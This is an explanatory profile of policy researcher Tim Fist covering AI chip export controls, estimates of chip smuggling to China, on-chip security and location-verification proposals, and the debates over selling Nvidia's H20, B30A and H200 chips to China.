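# Tim Fist on compute governance, chip smuggling and building American AI infrastructure

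## Who is Tim Fist, and why does he focus on AI chips?

Tim Fist is a technology policy researcher who works on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. He directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation think tank in Washington, and is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank. In his proposals, most of them written with colleagues, he looks to chips and data centers as the means by which a government can steer AI.

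He worked as a machine learning engineer for four years before moving into policy, according to AIGI, the University of Oxford's AI governance group. He spent some of that time at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy. ITIF, another Washington think tank, says he was also head of product there. Some of the code he wrote now runs on a satellite. He then became head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, a company developing AI hardware. By 2023 he was a fellow at CNAS, where he worked on governing AI through computing hardware, according to a description that year by SEMI, the chip industry association. By June 2024 he was publishing at IFP. He is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, researching the security of AI chips. IFP's *Emerging Technology* team page, which features a report from August 2026, still lists him as director.

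### Why compute can be governed

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training it means repeatedly running data through those numbers, measuring the error and adjusting them, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Stacks of fast memory beside the chip supply it with data, and fast links to other chips let thousands of them work on one task as a cluster. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

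Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects. A chip leaves a factory, crosses a border and draws power in a building, and only one company can use it at a time. People can also count chips, at least roughly. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, and a skilled engineer can change employers or countries.

A recent example shows how roughly chips can be counted. In January 2026 the US government capped sales of certain chips to China at half of what US buyers had already bought. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated how many chips the cap would allow. They started with an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had sold about two million H200s. The United States holds roughly 85 percent of the world's AI compute outside China, so they assumed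 that US customers had bought 85 percent of the H200s, or 1.7 million. Half of that is 850,000. Adding a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD raised the ceiling to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. Two of the inputs are estimates and one is an assumption, but the result is good enough to use in policy debates, and nobody could do a similar calculation for algorithms.

Few firms can make the chips, and this matters as much as being able to count them. Nvidia designs the H200, but TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, and TSMC's chief executive has said its most advanced capacity is "about three times short" of demand. The fast memory comes mainly from three companies, one of which, South Korea's SK Hynix, controls about 60 percent of the market and has sold out for 2026. A rule that binds a handful of companies in friendly countries can therefore cover almost every advanced chip in the world.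 Egan and Sanders estimate China's own 2026 production at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s, but they averaged two very different estimates and warn that the true figure could be much higher.

Compute governance is worth a government's effort only if more compute makes AI better. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, recalls in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that his colleagues bet in 2021 and 2022 that models would improve quickly because developers would train them with more computing power. A persistent objection is that better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. It drew attention in Washington in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it reported training cheaply. Fist testified to a House committee that April on what the United States should learn from DeepSeek. Egan and Sanders reasonably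 reply that Chinese AI companies themselves name the shortage of chips as their main bottleneck.

Counting chips as they leave the factory is easier than knowing where they end up. Huawei, which is under US sanctions, appears to have used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Smugglers also move finished chips into China, and Fist has worked on estimating how many and on security features in the chips that might expose the smuggling. Renting is simpler still, since a customer can use a chip over the internet. The few friendly countries that control the supply may also lose that control. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had apparently built a prototype of the lithography machine needed for the most advanced chips. Until then, only one Dutch company could make these machines.

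### US chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US export controls on chips. These rules, which have changed direction more than once, forbid some sales abroad and require a license for others.

| Date | US action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS issues its first broad controls on AI chips | Nvidia needs a license to sell its A100 and H100 to China |
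| October 2023 | BIS tightens the technical limits | The A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China, need a license too |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Three tiers of countries, with limits on sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The government requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Sales of Nvidia's main chip for China stop |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Exporters never have to comply with the tiers |
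| August 2025 | The government reverses itself on the H20 | Nvidia and AMD may sell to China if they pay the government 15 percent |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow H200 sales to China | The government is to take 25 percent |
| January 2026 | BIS issues a rule for the H200 and similar chips | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial, with a cap on volume |
| November 2026 | BIS issues a rule on overseas data centers | Chinese firms face new barriers to renting chips abroad; sales to five more countries need licenses |
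| December 2026 | Congress considers further limits | H200 sales remain legal with a license, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |

The early rows show BIS revising its rules as Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within them. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS then dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per area of silicon. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculates far more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

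BIS announced the Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The rule covered the whole world and sorted importing countries into three tiers, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed at the time. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some unpublished AI models, as a Lawfare podcast explained. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before exporters had to comply.

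From August 2025 the government was taking a share of sales that it had earlier blocked. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, and a second Lawfare discussion considered whether the 15 percent deal amounted to one. The January 2026 arrangement appears designed to avoid this problem. The chips must stop at a US testing laboratory on their way to China, so the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff when they enter the United States. Exporters must also certify that no US order is delayed and that no prohibited user will get access. Egan and Sanders thought these promises almost entirely unenforceable.

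By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips under the rule for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a House committee report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is close to the ceiling Egan and Sanders calculated in January, although the committee's count includes Chinese-owned firms outside China and measures approvals rather than deliveries. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

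The November 2026 rule dealt with renting. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Data centers and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licenses because the Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent there have a higher than normal risk of being diverted, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that the proper restrictions were now in place.

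Many in Congress disagree. Their bills had gained momentum after allegations of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures, which their backers want in the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The president wants the defense money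 and would find that bill hard to veto. Even so, one advocate quoted by Marketplace put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at no more than 65 percent (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

### Competition with China and AI safety

Fist has two motives for his work, and AIGI and MATS each describe one. AIGI says he studies compute at CNAS "through a national security lens". MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists his subjects as compute policy and "differential technological development". This is the idea that a society can try to speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. The aim is to have the defenses in place before the dangerous technologies arrive.

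Chips are one of the few places where somebody could put that idea into practice, because a government that controls compute has some say over who builds the most powerful systems and under what conditions. On this view, an American lead is useful for safety as well as power, because it gives the leading developers room for caution and gives Washington something to attach conditions to. TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025), an automated summary of a May 2025 interview, describes Fist as worried about both safety and power. According to the summary, he thinks that a planned sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates had weak guardrails against diversion to China, and that Washington badly underestimates how fast AI is advancing and leaves research for the public benefit unfunded.

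Export controls mostly serve both aims, competition and safety. Competition depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Safety depends much more on absolute levels, meaning how powerful a system anyone can build and how well its builders understand it. Keeping chips out of China improves the ratio and limits how powerful a system can be built there, so a person who cares about either aim can support it.

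Building more compute at home is harder to reconcile with safety. Egan and Sanders point out that if US compute keeps tripling each year while sales to China stay fixed, the American lead widens, and after two years the United States would have nine times the compute it started with. But the chips already in China would still be there, and they judged that the permitted number was enough to train models at least as good as the American frontier of early 2026. The wider lead would therefore leave the danger from misuse in China unchanged, while American companies would have nine times the compute for building systems that they may not know how to control. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to proceed more carefully, and a government that justifies its building program by the race with China will find it hard to ask for that.

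Export controls also create a slower conflict between competition and safety. They give China a reason to make its own chips, and Beijing has been acting on it. Its customs officers have reportedly told agents that H200s may not enter the country, and officials have told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Someone concerned only with competition can accept this as long as the Chinese chips are worse. The loss is greater for safety, because US rules and the security features in Nvidia chips don't apply to clusters of Huawei chips. If the two governments ever wanted to agree on limits to dangerous AI, each would need a way to check the other's clusters, and Beijing would have little reason to trust American hardware for this after Washington had spent years using chips to hold China back.

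At CNAS, Fist worked on governing AI through hardware, above all by controlling chips. He has continued that work at IFP and, starting with the series *Compute in America* in 2024, has also studied how to get the largest clusters built in the United States, with strong security, before China or the Gulf states build them.

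## How many AI chips are smuggled to China, and could the chips help stop it?

Smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, according to the central estimate in Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Grunewald and Fist wrote that the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had been working on the question with Fist since 2023.

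The number of AI chips smuggled to China has to be estimated because nobody can count them. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and the servers may pass through several distributors before they reach a user. A US exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, so it has little reason to ask where the chips went next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

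The news site The Information uncovered a case that shows what that officer faced. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center. The smugglers kept the chips in the data center for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, then shipped them to China.

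### How the estimate works

Grunewald and Fist used a simulation to estimate the number of smuggled chips. A computer draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, and the estimate is the spread of the results.

The simulation has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers outside China, relabel the chips and ship them to China. In the other, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. They order large quantities from server makers, keep some chips so that the business looks genuine and send the rest to China.

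| Route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Vendors selling controlled chips in China | 38 to 150 |
| Shell companies | Chips sold per vendor each month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Front cloud companies | Number of fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Front cloud companies | Chips ordered per front in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Front cloud companies | Share of those chips sent to China | 40 to 99 percent |

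The vendor range starts from a Wall Street Journal investigation that found about 70 sellers advertising online and made contact with 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the real number could be half or double that. The sales figures come from press reports of deals. The limit on cloud orders is a guess about how much a front company could buy before journalists noticed. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

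The estimate for the shell-company route alone is close to the headline figure. The geometric means of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which gives 75 × 130 × 12, or 117,000 chips a year. Almost all the uncertainty is in sales per vendor, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. Learning what a typical vendor sells would therefore improve the estimate far more than finding more vendors.

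Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single chips. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-chip listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of roughly 100,000 chips. But only some sellers, all on one site, stated their stock, and some of the listings are probably fake. The researchers sensibly treat the listings as evidence that a market exists and don't rely on them to estimate its size.

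They compared the smuggled chips with the other AI chips China acquired in 2024, mainly Huawei's chips and about a million H20s that Nvidia had sold legally. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the new compute for training models, with a median of 10 percent. For running models the median was 6 percent, because the H20 is much better suited to that work.

### Testing the estimate

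The pair had made a forecast in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), before most of this evidence existed. They guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. For 2024, they gave a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 chips if there was a concerted effort. Their later median estimate is eleven times as high. They correctly expected smuggling to grow but greatly underestimated how much, although their simulations had allowed for hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

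The main change between the two estimates was in the news coverage. During 2024, several newspapers described brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, and the 2025 estimate extrapolates from those reports. This could bias the estimate in either direction. Reporters are more likely to hear about a large deal than a typical one, and sellers may exaggerate, but the most professional smugglers presumably don't talk to reporters. Grunewald and Fist also concede that they modeled the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail.

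They sometimes write with more confidence than their model supports. They say in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips, and in another that this is "more likely than not". Their range starts at 10,000, so it can support only the weaker claim.

Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a higher total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than one H100 equivalent. For the number of individual chips smuggled in 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000, fairly close to the earlier estimate of 140,000.

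That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI blended two estimates. One, based on resale within China, uses the same vendor range for 2024 and much the same sales range as Grunewald and Fist, who also commented on Epoch's work. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate also started from Grunewald and Fist's figure.

Epoch AI's other estimate is a better check. It starts with the chips reported missing outside China in indictments and news investigations, about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 700,000 from the resale estimate. But the adjustment for undetected smuggling is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly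 by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list, and the others total fewer than 30,000 chips. B200s, which Nvidia launched in December 2024, make up half of one of these cases and four-fifths of the other. So the list is decent evidence of very large-scale smuggling in 2025, if the allegations are true, but it does little to confirm the figure for 2024.

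### Prosecutions and Nvidia's testimony

The larger of the two cases concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. By April 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and alleges that brokers sent most of that company's servers there.

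The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose former executive is at the center of the Nvidia scandal. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations on the list, though a plea deal in one smaller case, Hao Global, covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

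Jensen Huang used to say he was certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On December 1, 2026, he spent nearly 12 hours with House investigators and mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

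Huang's answer may be true and still support Grunewald and Fist's complaint, because a company is safer not knowing if the law mainly punishes what it knew. Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026) quotes a Republican House chair using that phrase. According to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company.

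### Better enforcement

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations in 2025. Under their proposals, chip companies and distributors would check their buyers more thoroughly, and owners would notify BIS when they transferred more than 100 controlled chips to someone else or moved them abroad. Chip designers would add location verification to their chips. Intelligence agencies would help BIS map the smuggling networks. Whistleblowers would receive a share of the penalties, and private citizens could sue violators on the government's behalf. Congress would raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. BIS had only about $55 million for enforcement in 2024, when smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

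In 2023 they had suggested a simpler scheme, with a registry of exported chips and random inspections. If *N* chips out of *S* have gone missing, one random draw fails to pick a missing chip with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* draws all fail with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. Suppose there are a million controlled chips abroad and BIS wants a 90 percent chance of noticing if smugglers have taken 10,000. Then *n* is ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), or about 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. The whole program would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff, including capacity for many more inspections later.

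The arithmetic is attractive but applies only to chips in the registry. By 2025 the two thought smugglers could fool human inspectors too easily, and they wanted the chips to perform the checks instead.

### A chip that needs a license

Fist had already worked on a more ambitious version of that idea with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers. Their report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposes that every advanced data center chip contain a security module, a protected component that decides whether the rest of the chip may run. It would work like this:

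1. The module checks that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, is genuine and up to date. An owner who refused a security update would be left with a chip that didn't work.
2. Where the rules require it, the module also looks for an operating license, a digital key for that particular chip. The key expires, and the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew it.
3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip.
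4. While the chip is running, it can prove facts about itself and its work to someone far away. This is remote attestation. The chip works in a sealed area that its owner can't tamper with, and signs a statement about, for example, how much computation a training run used. The other party can trust the statement without seeing the data or the model.

The operating license is the important part for smuggling because if BIS learned that a batch had gone missing, the issuer could stop renewing the chips' licenses, and they would stop working even in China. A buyer would risk $120 million of hardware becoming useless within months.

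Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

The authors therefore distinguish three settings: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the first, users have little reason to attack the chip. In the second, they might attack it but need to avoid being caught, so it can be enough if tampering leaves permanent marks that an occasional inspector would see. In the third, they don't care who finds out, so the chip has to resist the attack by itself. A smuggled chip in China is in the third setting because no American inspector will look at it, so the use that would help most against smuggling is also the hardest to secure.

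The report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, they could send out a basic operating license as a firmware update for chips going to risky places.

The companies would need a reason to do this work, so the authors proposed "advance export market commitments". Governments have made similar commitments for vaccines, promising to buy a product if somebody develops it. The Commerce Department would promise access to foreign markets to firms that built specified security features. It might agree not to extend the controls to more countries, or it might treat applications to sell to lower-risk Chinese customers more generously. The firms would recover lost sales at no cost to the government.

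The bargain is clever, but it depends on companies believing that the promise will last. The US has reversed its chip policy several times since, and BIS has extended license requirements to more countries. The government has also weakened its offer, now that it licenses some sales to China without requiring these features.

### Location verification

Location verification requires much less of the chip. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so in a 10-millisecond round trip the signal covers at most about 2,000 km, and the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

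If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan is harder, because Taiwan is only about 130 km from the mainland at the closest point. The chip would have to reply to a server there in little more than a millisecond, so the servers would have to be close to the data centers.

Grunewald and Fist think chip designers could add the feature to controlled chips through a firmware update. The owner would decide when to run the test, and the designer would learn only the chip's rough location. BIS could make regular tests a condition of importing chips. When a batch stopped responding, investigators would know which chips had disappeared and who had bought and sold them. This would have helped with the Malaysian order, which Epoch AI says was so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia. The smugglers needed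 to keep the chips in Malaysia for only a few weeks, and the chips would have missed a monthly test soon after leaving.

The test has several limits. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken or in storage. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it, and the reply doesn't show what the chip is computing. If someone extracts the secret key, another computer near the server can answer in the chip's place. A smuggled chip also keeps working after it fails the test, unless an operating license stops it.

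### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Congress has taken up the lighter option. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on controlled chips within six months. Exporters would have had to tell BIS about any chip that could no longer be verified as outside the countries of concern.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose among about four kinds, including timed replies and periodic audits of the data center. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that a company with advance notice can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.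 This is a serious weakness, and the 2023 sampling scheme also depends on owners not knowing which chips BIS will pick.

By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act and two other chip bills in the annual defense bill. Tim Scott's approval was the last they needed, according to Faisal. The final text had not been published, and Congress had not yet voted on it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Huang has since told the Senate that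 Nvidia has developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of its chips, so it is now hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

Nvidia also objects on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should have no back doors or kill switches. He wrote that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any hidden way into a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. He did not object to optional software that users control.

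CNAS had anticipated part of this in its 2024 report, which said that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, since the mechanisms can be public and can protect users' data. This is a good answer for location verification, because a server that times a chip's signed reply doesn't gain access to the chip or the power to turn it off. It is a weaker answer for the operating license, which is effectively a kill switch, even if a publicly known one. Someone who stole the issuer's signing keys might be able to disable or unlock many chips, and a foreign buyer would have to trust the US government never to withhold renewals in a trade dispute. Grunewald and Fist left the operating license out of their six recommendations in 2025.

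Fleet Intelligence is close to the optional software that Reber was willing to accept. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would agree to use it. Smugglers have the most reason to refuse, so the software will miss many smuggled chips unless BIS or Nvidia makes using it a condition of sale.

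## Who should be allowed to buy or rent American AI chips?

Chinese companies can get many American chips without smuggling them. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. Fist's IFP report *The H20 Problem* (2025) estimates that this would buy roughly 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each, enough to more than double China's stock of H20s.

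The H20's fast memory made it about 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, or running a finished model. When BIS set its limits, developers used inference mostly to serve customers. By 2025 they also used it to improve their models, by generating synthetic training data, doing reinforcement learning, and letting models reason for longer before answering. IFP wanted BIS either to limit memory bandwidth too, which is how fast memory can supply data to the chip, or to control any data center chip packaged with memory that was already controlled when sold alone.

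IFP argued that the orders were probably illegal anyway. US rules forbid exporting chips for a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion single-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and they fit in less than half the space. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips over almost 500 separate clusters, which is hard to believe. The evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. A Tencent code repository mentioned H20s, but its instructions covered only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training.

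Shortly after publication, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 under the supercomputer rule. The restriction lasted until the revenue-sharing deal in August, which Fortune (2025) said made the controls "something like a bargaining chip".

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a country with only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model, so banning their export suggests to Beijing that Washington wants to hold back China's growth in general. He has a point about how Beijing would read a ban. But Chinese developers also had H800s and smuggled H100s, which they could keep for training while using H20s for inference.

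### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. At a House hearing in April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, submitted a statement with the heading "China Has Caught Up" (Thierer, 2025). Fist, who testified at the same hearing, disagreed. He estimated that DeepSeek's models were on par with American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the frontier (Fist, 2025).

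Grunewald and Fist gave the fuller argument in June. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023 and which were only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the chips available elsewhere. The models therefore came too early to test the tighter controls. They also argued that DeepSeek would have made better models with better chips, and its founder had named the chip bans as the company's problem. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly argues that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in earlier versions of the controls.

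This is a fair reading of V3, but Fist plays down how efficient the model was. He estimated that a comparable American model had needed about ten times as many chips for the same three months, and he described V3 as not far off the industry's trend. On that trend, the cost of reaching a given performance falls about fourfold a year, or 2.5-fold over eight months. DeepSeek therefore beat the trend by a factor of about four, if the outside estimate for the American model is right. The word "legal" is also questionable, because *The H20 Problem* says that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably breached the supercomputer rule. The company may have bought its chips lawfully but used them unlawfully.

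If Fist is right, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind as their H800s aged and American companies moved to newer chips. That hasn't clearly happened. In late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models are still only some months behind the strongest American ones. This is some evidence against Fist's claim to Congress that export controls are the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to Chinese parity. The evidence is limited because Chinese companies also had smuggled and rented chips. By July 2026 Beijing had reportedly let Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance buy H200s as well, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

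They may also have had help from American models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. In April 2025 a House committee accused DeepSeek of using data "unlawfully obtained" from US AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

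Distillation helps Fist's case in one way, since a company that learns from American models will find it hard to overtake them. But if distillation is enough to keep Chinese developers within months of the frontier, withholding chips achieves less than he told Congress. The strongest evidence against him would be a Chinese model that matched the best American models without learning from American outputs, and that was trained on a known number of Chinese chips or of chips that were still legal after 2023.

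### The B30A and the H200

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's flagship B300 with about half the performance at half the price. Fist said in *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* that China could buy twice as many and get the same performance. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a report against the sale that Fist co-wrote, estimated that a B30A cluster would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, mostly because it needs twice as much networking.

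The IFP report then estimated how sales would change the American lead. US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and about 75 percent of them, or 5.17 million, would normally stay in the United States. China would make the equivalent of 167,000, giving the United States a 31-fold lead.

| Scenario for 2026 | US lead in compute produced that year |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
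| No exports, but smuggling continues | 11 to 12 times |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | Between a US lead of 1.6 times and a Chinese lead of 1.1 times |

The lower figure in each range assumes that manufacturers can't expand production, so that every chip for China is one fewer for everyone else.

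These ratios cover only one year's new chips. For supercomputers already running, the report estimates a US lead of about five times. The smuggling scenario uses Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. At the bottom of their range, 10,000, the lead would be about 28 times. Estimates of Chinese production also vary. The report's figure for 2026 is equivalent to more than 600,000 H200s, while an IFP report five months later implied about 250,000. Large sales would clearly shrink the lead, but the exact multiples are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

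After President Trump turned down the B30A, attention moved to the H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), another paper Fist co-wrote, described it as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly Hopper chips. With H200s, Chinese companies could match a Blackwell training cluster for about 50 percent more money, and Khan and colleagues expected Beijing to pay part of that. Unlimited sales would cut the American lead in new compute from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. The ranges are wide because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and few companies were yet using this for training.

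Nvidia had advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues divided that by 2 for the number format, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which left an advantage of 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the most doubtful. It applies only if the work doesn't need large groups of tightly linked chips, or if Chinese engineers can link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. For the work that suits Blackwell best, Khan and colleagues say the advantage could be as high as five times.

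### Would sales to China leave fewer chips for US customers?

The government approved H200 sales the day after that report came out. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters had to certify that there would be no supply diversion, meaning Chinese buyers wouldn't get chips or factory capacity that would otherwise have gone to US customers. The rule included no method for checking this, but IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) proposed one.

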